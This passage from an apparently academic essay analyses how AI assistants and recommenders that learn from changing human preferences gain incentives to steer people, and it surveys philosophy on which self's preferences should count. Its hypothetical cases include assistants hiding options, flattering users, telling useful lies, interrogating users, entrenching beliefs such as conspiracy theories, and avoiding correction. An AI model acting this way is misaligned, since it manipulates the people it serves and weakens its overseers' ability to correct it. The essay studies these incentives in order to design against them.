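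Such an expert is hard to find for Bob, because the expert and the fool would be the same man at different times. The system could ask converted Bob about situations he isn't in, but he wants it to show him conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them. Unconverted Bob would object, but he isn't there to ask. The system could consult a reading it took before his conversion, but that would again give authority to an old snapshot.

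### Plans that ignore a foreseeable change

A TI-ignoring system may predict that a person's preferences will change and still not take that change into account when it plans. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable diamond-making process. It knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change its reward function. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. When it later reads the new preferences, it can't stop the process.

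Mara's assistant could make the same mistake with a piano that she has inherited and never plays. Even if the assistant is almost certain that she will take up the piano next year, it scores the future by her present preferences. It would therefore have reason to sell the piano, both to bring in money and to leave her more evenings for chess.

When preferences alternate, the system also keeps undoing its own work. Suppose Alice is careful about her health one week and relaxed the next. In careful weeks the assistant pays $20 to join a meal service, and in relaxed weeks it cancels. It pays the fee again every two weeks, although a more expensive service without a joining fee would suit her better. Using a fixed snapshot of her preferences avoids the repeated fees by ignoring what she wants in half of the weeks.

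### Other people's influence

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that TI-ignoring agents are unlikely to protect their reward functions from accidents and adversaries. Such agents also have no reason to repair the user's means of giving feedback if it breaks, so a system that reads preferences again at every step might lose the ability to read them.

An assistant that plans Mara's evenings for her is similarly indifferent to an advertiser who tries to change her tastes. But if Mara plans her own evenings, the assistant gains by keeping away anyone whose influence would lower its score. This would protect her from some manipulators, but it would also keep away a good piano teacher.

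A manipulator who manages to persuade the person also gains the assistant's help. If an online casino persuades Alice that she wants to gamble, the assistant adds gambling to its standard the next time it reads her preferences, and starts looking for games. An assistant with a fixed snapshot of her earlier preferences would refuse to help her gamble.

A designer can try to repair these faults through the reward function, for example by penalising plans that are hard to reverse. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that the reward model must always be accurate enough to reject any plan that takes control away from the user. They leave open whether designers can achieve this in complex environments.

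### Retraining now and then

Developers rarely learn a new reward function before every action. They would usually retrain the reward model periodically, and the system would follow a fixed snapshot between updates. This takes less computation than relearning at every step, and it limits how long the system can act on an outdated reading of the person's preferences. Derek's assistant, for example, would stop encouraging him at the first update after he became unhappy.

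Retraining may not help Bob. Suppose he starts out converted, the developers update the reward model once a month, and he recovers in the middle of the month. The system still uses the old model, so it shows him conspiracy theories at the next step, which is enough to reconvert him before the next update. Re-reading at every step protects him only because the system reads his preferences before it can undo his recovery. For a person like Bob, the time between updates has to be shorter than the time the system needs to change him back.

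The effect of retraining also depends on what the developers retrain. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by how much watch time they were likely to bring over the whole session. The system chose only the next video at each step, but the predicted watch time depended on everything that came later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that when a company repeatedly deploys such a system, collects new data and retrains the predictor, each round improves on the previous policy. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges to the policy that a reinforcement learner would find by maximising long-term watch time directly.

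This kind of retraining can therefore bring back the incentive to steer people, because the updated predictions reflect people's latest tastes, including any the system has given them. Carroll and colleagues add that accurate predictions are hard to get and that real recommenders also filter and reorder their results, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

### Planning only one step ahead

When the system plans only one step ahead, the re-read snapshot and the real-time objective are the same rule, because both score that step by the preferences the person has at that step. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes close to this rule if we count each response as one step. Training rewards the next response instead of the whole conversation, so in a long conversation the chatbot in effect makes a new one-step plan at every turn.

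A short horizon leaves little to gain from keeping a person the same, as section 4's formula shows. It also limits what an agent can learn, since the agent can't practise influence that takes ten steps if its training covers only five. But the same limit applies to useful influence, such as teaching someone a difficult subject over many lessons.

Reading preferences again at every step does not prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. For example, a chatbot can guess what a user would like to hear and flatter them within a single response. It is less clear whether an assistant that plans only one step ahead would stop encouraging Derek once he was unhappy. Carroll and colleagues list this case under two objectives that are identical at a horizon of one step, but give opposite answers for the two.

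The effect of real-time scoring can be hard to predict over a longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which influence loses points for two steps and then brings rewards that shrink over time. Influencing the person is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. A real system may also have several ways to influence people, so a recommender with a longer horizon might switch from clickbait to building addictive habits.

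### Static and dynamic alignment

A broader argument for re-reading preferences is that AI systems should follow people as they change. A statically aligned system keeps the goals people had when developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned system aims at whatever people want at the time. Similarly, someone who asks to book the best-reviewed restaurant in town for next month may mean the restaurant that tops the list now, or whichever one tops it on the night.

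One argument for dynamic alignment is that people revise their ideas of harm and welfare. A society might come to count animal suffering as a harm, but a static system would keep ignoring it. If moral views tend to improve, it also seems presumptuous to bind later generations to ours.

This is a good argument for accepting changes people have already made, and a system that rereads preferences at every step does accept them. But moral change usually begins when some people read, argue and live differently, and the system scores the effects of those activities by the views people hold today. A system serving a whole society could accept each new consensus and still slow down the next one.

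Another argument is that a dynamic system must accept correction because its goal is to do what people now want, whereas a static system might resist a shutdown that would stop it from pursuing its goals. A TI-ignoring re-reader does accept correction, but a TI-considering one has reason to run from the expert. Even the TI-ignoring system only tolerates correction and may carelessly make it impossible.

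Defenders of dynamic alignment can argue that it leaves people freer than static alignment, even if both kinds of system might influence them. A static system would hold people to one set of preferences, while a dynamic one would let them have any that were easy enough to satisfy. This description fits a system with a real-time objective, but not the re-read snapshot, which gains nothing by making people easier to please and can hold them to the preferences it read last. The number of preferences a system allows is also a poor measure of freedom. A system that turns Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist lets his preferences change, but it chooses the change for him.

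Static alignment has an advantage when later changes in the preferences a system reads are more likely to come from an attack than from people changing their minds. A system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste shouldn't stop because an intruder has fed it false evidence that nobody wants the warning. But later generations may have good reasons to change how the warning works or who can enter the site. A dynamic system would let them, but it would need strong protection against false readings of their preferences.

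Frequent readings also reduce people's privacy. A system that uses a fixed snapshot needs information about a person only once, while one that reads preferences at every step has to ask constantly or infer what the person wants from their messages, location and browsing. The same data could reveal beliefs and moods that the person never agreed to share.

Even if an assistant reads a person's preferences perfectly at every moment, it still has to choose which of them to follow. Someone who resolves at New Year to exercise for half an hour a day may, at 11:30 pm on 10 January, want only to go to bed. If the assistant always follows the strongest wish of the moment, it can't help them keep the resolution.

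## Learning, better information and the wish to change

A defender of current preferences can reply that the assistants in these examples interpret those preferences too crudely. Mara's assistant records that she chooses chess, but not what she believes about the piano, what she would choose if she knew more, or whether she wants to stay open to new interests. If it took these into account, it might have a reason to tell her about the lesson.

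### Separating beliefs from preferences

People often choose differently after learning a fact, even though they still want the same thing. Suppose Alice takes a daily tablet to prevent migraines. She values a day without a migraine at 10 and any other day at 0. She believes brand A works on 80% of days and brand B on 50%, so she takes A. A new trial then shows that A works on only 40% of days, while she was right about B. If she hears about the trial, she will switch to B.

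From her choices, a system might learn that a day on A is worth 8 to her and a day on B is worth 5. It could instead learn that she wants days without migraines. Over the next ten days, the two readings give these scores:

| What the system scores | Alice never hears about the trial | Alice hears about it and switches |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings of the tablets | 80 | 50 |
| Days without a migraine | 40 | 50 |

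A system that scores the tablets gains 30 points by hiding the trial from the patient, just as Mara's assistant gains by hiding the lesson. Scoring migraine-free days instead would give the system 10 points for telling the patient about the trial.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a system could learn goals and beliefs separately when people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly, and the robot loses 1 point for each step. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps that end elsewhere. Someone might prefer A because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. If the system assumes the person knows the layout, it will conclude they want the robot at the left edge.

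Marklund and Van Roy instead give each clip the score

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

where $r$ is the reward the person assigns to each step and $V$ is the further reward they expect after the clip ends. The mistake about the grid then shows up in $V$, and $r$ still describes what the person wants.

They prove that this works under two conditions. Some reward function must express the person's preferences over whole futures, and the person must judge each clip by the future they imagine will follow it. The second condition also requires the imagined future to settle into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. This excludes choices that people expect to permanently change their lives, and these choices often matter most for preference freezing.

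Beliefs do affect the ratings from which AI systems learn. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied three groups of 46 people. One group saw a video of a self-driving car driving well, another saw a video of it crashing, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared clips of fast and cautious driving, all of it legal. The group that saw the crash favoured caution more than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. Written comments suggest that the crash lowered people's opinion of the car's skill, but it may also have made them nervous about driving, and a system that learned only from the ratings couldn't distinguish these effects.

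Current reward-learning methods mix beliefs, moods and values together, and Carroll and colleagues argue that even deciding where to separate them takes a value judgement. Someone who has just had breakfast doesn't want another one, which could be a new preference or an old preference for eating when hungry. Someone who eats a doughnut after resolving not to may have changed their mind or given in to temptation. Carroll and colleagues would generally not count hunger or new beliefs as changes in what a person wants, but they expect that designers often won't be able to separate these from preferences and will have to treat them all as one thing.

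Even a perfect separation would still reward the assistant for useful lies. Suppose that Alice finds the trial unconvincing, but would switch if the assistant falsely told her that brand A causes strokes. The lie would also score 50, because it leads her to the better tablet. Carroll and colleagues suggest rating events as the person would if they had correct beliefs. The assistant would then gain nothing by making Alice falsely believe that her tablets work, but it could still gain by telling her a falsehood that improves her choices.

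Kanwal and Tran propose a rule against such falsehoods, which they call epistemic integrity. For each belief $b^{(j)}$ that shapes the person's preferences, let $\mathcal{E}$ measure how far it is from the evidence. The system may use a policy only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_{t+1})\big]\le \mathcal{E}(b^{(j)}_t).$$

The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. It forbids the story about strokes but doesn't require the assistant to mention the trial, because Alice's error stays the same if she hears nothing. Mara's assistant could even take down a poster about the piano lesson, since the rule compares her errors tomorrow with her errors today, not with the errors she would have had if the poster had stayed up.

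### Treating the real preference as fixed but unknown

Mara's case seems different from Alice's, because no new fact about pianos leads her to take up the piano. But she may learn a fact about herself. Perhaps she would always have valued an evening of piano at 12 if she had known what playing was like, and her rating of 2 was a bad guess. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes models of this kind, in which people gradually discover a stable set of preferences. In these models, an AI system can aim at those preferences from the start.

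*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the problem as a game between a person and a robot that share one reward function, which only the person knows and the robot must infer from the person's actions. In one experiment, the person steered the robot around a map for the first half of the game, then the robot took over. A person who simply pursued reward went to the best spot and stayed there. The robot inferred the rewards much more accurately when the person chose the route that would teach it most, which visited both of the good areas.

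Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call a related design direct learning. The agent scores states by a fixed reward function $\Theta_*$, which it can't observe. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each possible $\Theta_*$. It also has a likelihood, which says how probable each piece of user feedback $D$ would be if a given $\Theta_*$ were the right one. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P(\Theta_*\mid D)\propto P(D\mid\Theta_*)\,P(\Theta_*).$$

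No action can change $\Theta_*$, so the agent can't gain by making $\Theta_*$ easier to satisfy. Feedback can affect the agent's reward only by helping the agent choose better actions later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that such an agent's only possible instrumental goal for the feedback is to make it more informative about $\Theta_*$ (Claim 4).

Their claim needs the same three assumptions as Claim 2, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function. In their gridworld, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. One of the three assumptions, privacy, fails for Mara because sitting down at the piano both reveals a preference and changes how the evening goes.

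Suppose that Mara's assistant uses direct learning and thinks it equally likely that she really values a piano evening at 2 or at 12. It knows that she values chess at 10. Without the lesson, the best plan is ten evenings of chess, worth 100. If the lesson reveals which value is right, the expected score is

$$0.5\cdot 100+0.5\cdot 120=110.$$

The assistant now gains 10 points by telling her about the lesson, whereas under the fixed snapshot it gained 40 by hiding it. The odds and the evenings are the same. The only difference is that we now interpret the lesson as something that might reveal her taste rather than alter it.

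The assistant also can't plan to learn a more convenient answer. Before the lesson, it puts the chance that the value is 12 at 50%. Afterwards, it will put that chance at 0% or 100%, but the average over the two outcomes is still 50%, however the assistant gathers the evidence. This protects Mara from deliberate steering, but it doesn't stop the assistant from drawing the wrong conclusion.

#### When the model of the person is wrong

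An agent can't check its likelihood against $\Theta_*$, because it never observes $\Theta_*$. The designer has to supply the likelihood, usually by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues warn that this assumption doesn't hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports tests in which a robot and a simulated person tried to make the right dish, with the robot's model of the person sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When the person acted to teach the robot, the pair succeeded in 75% to 100% of trials, depending on the robot's model. When the person just cooked and sometimes made errors, the pair succeeded in 48% of trials if the robot's model was right and in 36% to 41% if it was wrong. Whether the person taught the robot affected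 success more than whether the robot's model was right. The tests did not include the harder case of a person who decides to cook something else.

Suppose the assistant's likelihood says that Mara does what she really prefers on 90% of evenings. Starting from even odds, it sees her play chess for 30 evenings and then the piano for 10. The odds that she really prefers chess are now

$$9^{30-10}=9^{20},$$

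or about 12 billion billion to one. The assistant treats the last ten evenings as ten mistakes. It would therefore keep suggesting chess to a committed pianist, and it would take another 20 evenings of piano to bring the odds back to even.

The designer can let the assistant consider whether Mara's preference changed after the thirtieth evening. Even if a change was initially a thousand times less likely than a constant love of chess, the evidence now favours it by about 3.5 million to one. But then Mara has had two preferences, and the designer must again decide which to score the next evening by.

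*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) keeps a single target but assumes that the person is still learning to act on it. The system tries to infer a person's reward function from choices that improve with experience. This would suit Mara if her early chess evenings came from inexperience, but it would suit Bob badly, because a system built to assume that choices improve would treat his later interest in conspiracy theories as better evidence of what he really wanted. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that designers need to know why people's answers changed before deciding which changes an AI system should follow.

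#### When the system is too eager to learn

Claim 4 allows an agent to seek information by unwelcome means. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Mara's assistant might hide her chess set for an evening to find out how much she likes the piano. If one evening is enough to settle the question, the expected score is

$$(0.5\cdot 2+0.5\cdot 12)+(0.5\cdot 90+0.5\cdot 108)=106.$$

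This is 6 points more than leaving her alone. The assistant would refrain if it knew that Mara's dislike of such experiments outweighed this gain, but it has to learn her preferences about experiments too.

As a safeguard, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning method, so that it has no reason to stop the user from changing the method. If direct learning caused trouble, the user could replace it with a method that always returns the current reward function. The agent would then follow the re-read snapshot and would again gain from hiding the lesson.

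#### When there may be nothing fixed to find

The approach fails if Mara's valuation of the piano didn't exist before the lesson. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes learning from changes in a person's values, which can happen through drift, a decision or a deeper transformation. After such a change, the new preferences needn't be better informed than the old ones.

Mara's behaviour may not show whether she discovered a preference or acquired a new one. Suppose one person discovers that she always had it in her to love the piano, and another comes to love it through months of practice. Both could give the same ratings on every day of their lives. The direct-learning assistant tells both of them about the lesson only because its designer assumed that both were making a discovery.

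### What people would want under better conditions

A designer could set aside what Mara prefers now and ask what she would prefer under ideal conditions. Philosophers developed this idea long before AI alignment. Carroll and colleagues cite Roderick Firth, who proposed in 1952 that we judge things as an ideal observer would. Firth thought this observer would have to know and perceive everything. In Richard Brandt's more modest 1959 version, the observer is fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, but otherwise a normal person.

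In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition" as a goal for AI. The AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person.

In the dynamic-reward model, all these proposals score the future by one privileged cognitive state $\theta^*$:

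$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}r_t(\theta^*)\Big].$$

This could help Mara. If an ideally informed Mara would value chess at 10 and the piano at 12, switching to the piano would gain 2 points an evening, and the assistant would have reason to promote it. But if the ideally informed Mara preferred chess, the assistant would still gain by hiding the lesson. Idealising changes $d$ in the formula $p\,q\,N\,d$, but the assistant still has reason to hold people to whatever standard it uses. It could also have reason to push someone away from the ideal state of mind, as when Derek's assistant turned an aspiring poet into a man who hated poetry.

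Nobody can ask ideal Mara, since people never reach that state. The designer would have to predict her answers and would find it hard to show that a prediction was wrong. If the real Mara disagreed, the assistant could always attribute the disagreement to her lack of information or calm.

The designer also has to justify the choice of ideal conditions. Franklin and colleagues argue that requirements such as being well informed or consistent are themselves meta-preferences, preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. One person may want to decide by calm reflection, while another trusts strong feelings more. The designer therefore has to know what kind of person Mara wants to be before idealising her in a way she would accept.

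### Counting the wish to change

Many people want to stay open to new interests, and a current-preference objective can include this wish because people hold it now. Carroll and colleagues' proposal to let reward functions rate changes of preference, mentioned earlier, shows how. Let $m_{\theta_0}(\theta_t,\theta_{t+1})$ be the value that the person, in the present state $\theta_0$, places on moving from one cognitive state to another. The fixed snapshot then becomes

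$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(r_t(\theta_0)+m_{\theta_0}(\theta_t,\theta_{t+1})\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that Mara gives $b$ points to developing a love of the piano. Hiding the lesson still scores 100. Telling her about it scores $60+0.5\,b$, because the lesson has a 50% chance of changing her. The assistant tells her about the lesson when $b$ is more than 80. This threshold is twice the 40 points gained by hiding the lesson, because she earns the bonus only half the time.

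She could instead object to the assistant interfering. The function $m$ would then have to depend on the assistant's action as well as the two states. If she subtracts $c$ points for hiding the lesson, hiding it scores $100-c$, and the assistant tells her about it if $c$ is more than 40.

Both thresholds grow with the length of the plan. Over a hundred evenings, the bonus would have to exceed 800 points, or the penalty 400 points. A designer who measured Mara's wish for openness over a few days could easily give it too little weight for an assistant that plans years ahead.

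A large bonus also gives the assistant a new reason to steer Mara. If every new interest earns 90 points, the assistant gains by changing her interests as often as possible. It could turn her into a pianist, then a gardener, then a chess player again. She probably wants the freedom to change in her own way, and a penalty for interference fits that wish better than a bonus does. But the designer would need a definition of interference that covers the assistant's silence.

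#### Limits that a longer plan can't outweigh

Kanwal and Tran's limits on which policies a system may use turn meta-preferences into constraints, so no number of chess evenings can make up for breaking one. Besides the rule about false beliefs, they propose four constraints. Applied to Mara, these give mixed results:

| Constraint | What it limits | Can the assistant still hide the lesson? |
|---|---|---|
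| Inner coherence | Conflict between a person's wants, goals, commitments and values | Yes, because a new hobby might cause conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the person's final preferences | Yes, because Mara still prefers chess at the end |
| Bounded influence | The size and speed of changes in preference, compared with a baseline policy | It depends on the baseline |
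| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the system is unsure what the person wants | Yes, if it is confident that she wants chess |

To apply bounded influence, suppose the designer measures Mara's state by her chance of being a pianist. This chance is 50% if she hears about the lesson and 0% if she doesn't, so the difference is 0.5 on each of ten evenings, or 5 in total. With a limit of 4, the assistant may not hide the lesson if the baseline assistant would have told her about it, and may not tell her if the baseline assistant would have said nothing.

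Kanwal and Tran say that the right baseline depends on the setting, and that in education it might be a human tutor. They also accept that not intervening is an inadequate baseline when someone's preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Empowerment comes closest to what Mara wants, because it protects her ability to shape her own future, including her beliefs and preferences. But empowerment matters most when the system is unsure about her, whereas an assistant has the strongest reason to hide the lesson when it is sure that she loves chess.

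#### People who don't want to change

Counting meta-preferences helps only people who want to be open to change. If Mara wants to remain a chess player, counting that wish gives the assistant even more reason to hide the lesson. This may be acceptable if she has thought her wish through, but the system would treat a wish that comes from fear or habit the same way.

Converted Bob wants to see conspiracy theories even if he stops believing them, so his view of how the system should treat a change of mind has changed along with his beliefs. The economist David George, whose work Carroll and colleagues discuss, based a theory of welfare on second-order preferences, another term for meta-preferences. He argued that these usually stay the same when people's tastes change, so they can serve as a standard for judging the change. Bob's meta-preferences don't provide a stable standard because they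 changed too. Using a fixed snapshot of them would also recreate the original problem for meta-preferences, because the assistant could gain by keeping them as they are.

#### Changes that nobody foresaw

The function $m$ has to give a value to every change that might happen. Mara can say in advance that she would like to take up an instrument, but she can't list interests she has never heard of. A general bonus for new interests would cover these cases, but it would also reward an interest in online gambling. If the designer gives unforeseen changes a value of zero, the assistant has the same reason to prevent them as before.

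#### Values that a person can't yet appreciate

People can foresee some changes that they can't properly judge beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that certain experiences both teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Becoming a parent is the best-known example. People without children can read about parenthood, but according to Paul they can't know what it would be like for them, so they can't choose by comparing how good life would feel with and without children.

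If an assistant asked a childless person to rate parenthood, on Paul's view the rating wouldn't measure what it was supposed to. More information wouldn't fix this, since the missing knowledge comes only with the experience. Paul suggests that people can still choose an experience because they want to discover who they will become. A designer could include this wish in $m$ as a value placed on finding out, whatever the result. But the assistant would have to weigh that value against the person's ratings of their current life, which they understand far better.

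In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that choices that change the self can have a rational basis. Callard considers people who work at acquiring a value, such as a student who takes a music class in order to appreciate music more. These people act on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial grasp of a value that they hope to understand better later. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless group Callard with Paul as denying that such choices have a rational basis.

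If Mara goes to the piano lesson as an aspirant, she already feels that her rating of 2 is too low, though she can't say what the right number is. An assistant that records only the 2 misses her reason for going. One that also records her wish to value music more will tell her about the lesson, but it can't work out from her current preferences how much chess she should give up for the piano, or whether to encourage her when she is bored with scales and wants to stop.

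## Whether present preferences deserve authority over later ones

An assistant could let Mara stop practicing her scales based on what she thinks now, or keep her practicing based on what she might think later. Philosophers have long argued about which of a person's preferences should guide a choice whose results come later. Economists face the same question when they ask whether a change that also altered people's tastes left them better off. Most of this work is about people choosing for themselves, without an assistant.

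### Reasons to follow present preferences

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, contrasted two theories of rational choice. On the self-interest theory, people have most reason to do what would make their own lives go best as a whole, with every part of a life counting equally. On the present-aim theory, they have most reason to do what would best fulfil the desires they have when they act, including their projects, intentions and other aims.

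The present-aim theory comes in three versions. The instrumental version takes people's desires as they are. The deliberative version replaces them with the desires people would have at that moment if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. The critical version also rejects desires that are irrational in themselves, and it may require people to have certain others. *Parfit's P* notes that the book ends by recommending the critical version.

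None of these versions requires people to be selfish or short-sighted. Someone can care now about being comfortable at eighty. On one form of the critical version, people must care equally about all parts of their lives when their own interests are at stake. But later desires count only if the person's present aims, or the aims they rationally ought to have, give them weight.

Parfit's main argument compares the words "I" and "now". A self-interest theorist thinks people can reasonably ignore desires that aren't their own. But anyone who deliberates is asking "What shall I do now?", and both "I" and "now" pick out a point of view. If people may ignore a desire because it belongs to someone else, it is hard to see why they may not also ignore one they don't have now. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now." The argument persuades only those who think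 people may favour themselves. Someone who thinks everybody's desires count equally can reject favouring either oneself or the present.

Parfit also uses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions. He expects that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity, all of which he now despises. The self-interest theory requires him to give both sets of values equal weight, so he should think twice before signing a petition that might embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit finds this indefensible, because the young man would have to treat what he believes is worthless as equal to what he believes is worthwhile. Saying that he will grow wiser doesn't answer this objection, because if he can foresee a particular change of mind and thinks the later view will be better justified, he has in effect already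 changed his mind.

This argument applies only to desires that rest on a judgement about what is worth wanting. Mara just enjoys chess more than the piano and doesn't think the piano is worthless, so the argument gives her present taste no special authority over a later one.

Later preferences can also result from the choice they are used to judge. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test under which a government may nudge its citizens when they themselves would judge the nudge legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. If such approval were enough, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would also pass the test, since he is glad of it once converted.

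*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) gives an example that doesn't involve a manipulator. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for the healthy child she could have had. Most people would think she should wait, although she would be glad later if she hadn't.

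People also deliberately stop themselves from acting on preferences they expect to have later. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him want to go to them, and that he would die if he did. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any orders he gave during the song. Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). If the crew had given equal weight to what Ulysses wanted at each moment, they would have had to take his later orders seriously.

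### Reasons to doubt them

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel argued that the force of a reason doesn't depend on when it applies. *Nagel's Internalism* describes his example of a traveller who will have reason to speak Italian on a future holiday in Italy. The traveller therefore has reason to enrol on a course and learn it now, even without any desire to study today. On this view the present is one time among others, and a person who counts only today's desires makes the same kind of mistake as someone who thinks only their own pain is bad.

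Nagel saw two ways for the young man to respond to his future values. If he is sure they are worthless, he can refuse to consider them. Or he can treat both his present and future values as preferences and follow the higher principle "Live in the life-style of your choice". He would then have reason to keep a path open to the respectable life he will want. The second response suits tastes like Mara's better than it suits moral convictions.

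Parfit also considers an objection to his own side of the argument, that it may be arrogant to assume my present values are more likely to be right than my later ones. He admits to finding this somewhat persuasive, but points out that the same reasoning applies to other people's values. If I should distrust my present values because they are merely the ones I hold now, I should also distrust them because they are merely mine, and give equal weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person.

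A different difficulty comes from desires that a person has lost. Between the ages of 7 and 24, what Parfit most wanted was to be a poet. He wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it, unlike someone who wants to swim when the moon rises only if they still feel like it then. He did stop, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. It is hard to believe that he therefore had a strong reason to write poems as an older man. (In the version of Carroll and colleagues, Derek comes to hate being a poet, which makes pushing him into it look worse. The original poet just lost interest.)

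In another of Parfit's cases, someone spends fifty years working and paying to save Venice, then becomes absorbed in a new passion and no longer cares. If past desires counted as much as present and future ones, and longer-lasting desires counted for more, fifty years of wanting to save Venice could outweigh everything the person wants in the few years they have left. They would then have to keep paying for a cause they will never care about again.

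Parfit uses these cases against the self-interest theory, but they also count against a fixed snapshot, because today's preferences eventually become past ones. The present-aim theory applies to people at every time, so once Mara is a pianist, it gives authority to her love of the piano and none to her old rating of 2. An assistant that keeps serving the old rating can't appeal to the theory. The re-read snapshot fits the theory much better, but the theory is only about what Mara has reason to do, not whether someone else may act on her present aims without telling her. If Mara heard about the lesson, she could decide for herself whether to risk becoming a pianist.

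Past circumstances also shape present preferences. In a fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster used this fable in 1982 to ask why anyone should judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants, when living in that society may have taught them to want only what they can get. If the fox's present opinion has authority, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. Mara's low rating of the piano might have a similar origin, if she grew up where nobody could afford one. An assistant that hides lessons from her would add to the effect, because she would have no piano within reach each time it measured her preferences.

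In *Prudence* (1980), Bricker states the general problem for anyone who hopes to avoid choosing which time's preferences should count. Whether people live prudently depends on their own concept of the good, but their values keep changing, so it isn't clear which concept is theirs.

### Letting each life judge itself

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers a person deciding whether to marry. Whether they marry or stay unmarried, they will prefer the other. Bykvist's main lesson is that whether you should choose a life does not depend on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it.

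The rule that follows from this is easiest to see in the grids of Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. Each row contains the attitudes a person would have while leading one life. Positive numbers mean that the person favours a life, and negative numbers that they dislike it. One of the grids fits the marriage case:

| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
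|---|---|---|
| If married | −2 | 0 |
| If unmarried | 8 | 6 |

In each row the person prefers the life they are not leading. If they are unmarried now and choose by present preferences, they will marry, because 8 is more than 6, and then dislike their life. Bykvist's rule compares only the numbers on the diagonal, which measure the person's attitude to the life they are actually leading. Marriage gets −2 and staying unmarried gets 6, so under this rule the person should stay unmarried.

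The rule can favour one life even when the person would prefer the other whichever they led. Suppose we change the top row to 0 for being married and −2 for being unmarried. The person now prefers marriage in either life, but the diagonal numbers are 0 and 6, so the rule still favours staying unmarried. Bykvist accepts this and gives up the principle that a life is better for someone if they would prefer it in either case. As support, he describes a person who would rate two lives equally whichever one they led, but would detest both in the first life and love both in the second. Comparing preferences would make the two lives equally good, which is hard to believe.

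For Mara, the diagonal contains 10 for an evening of chess as a chess player and 12 for an evening of piano as a pianist. The rule therefore favours the piano and ignores her present rating of 2. For Bob, it compares 10 for each step if he is left alone and unconverted to 100 for each step as a contented conspiracy theorist. The rule resembles the real-time objective and has the same problem. Bykvist has a partial answer, since the grids contain only preferences that have passed a filter, which could require them to be rational, autonomous and authentic. Bob's later preferences might fail it. But the result then depends mostly on the filter, and Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that philosophers have hardly considered what autonomy requires when a person's values change.

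Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects to a later paper in which Bykvist applied the diagonal rule to periods within one life. Moreno puts numbers on Nagel's example, with an adventurous youth followed by a quiet old age:

| | Attitude to the adventurous youth | Attitude to the quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

The diagonal rule counts the 10 and the 7 and ignores the rest. Moreno replies that the −5 can mean two things. It may mean only that the young self would hate to live quietly now. Similarly, someone who loves grapes now probably doesn't mind whether they eat any later, when they no longer like them. In that case, each self is happy to let the other decide how to live in its own time, and it is right to count only the diagonal. But the −5 may instead mean that the young self is unhappy now that their old age will be quiet.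 That is a real dissatisfaction, and Moreno sees no good reason to leave it out.

Unconverted Bob's objection to what he would see after his conversion is an attitude of the second kind, and the diagonal rule ignores it.

Moreno concludes that the numbers can be used to answer two separate questions. Each row's total measures how well off the person is at a time, given everything they care about then, which is 5 for the young self and 4 for the old. Each column's total measures how good a period is for the person, which is 7 for youth and 2 for old age. The row totals and the column totals each add up to 9 for the whole life, whereas the diagonal adds up to 17.

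### Giving every self a share

Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a committee. Each self $i$ has a utility function $U_i$, which gives a number to every outcome, and each gets a weight $\alpha_i$. The person should choose the option with the highest expected value of

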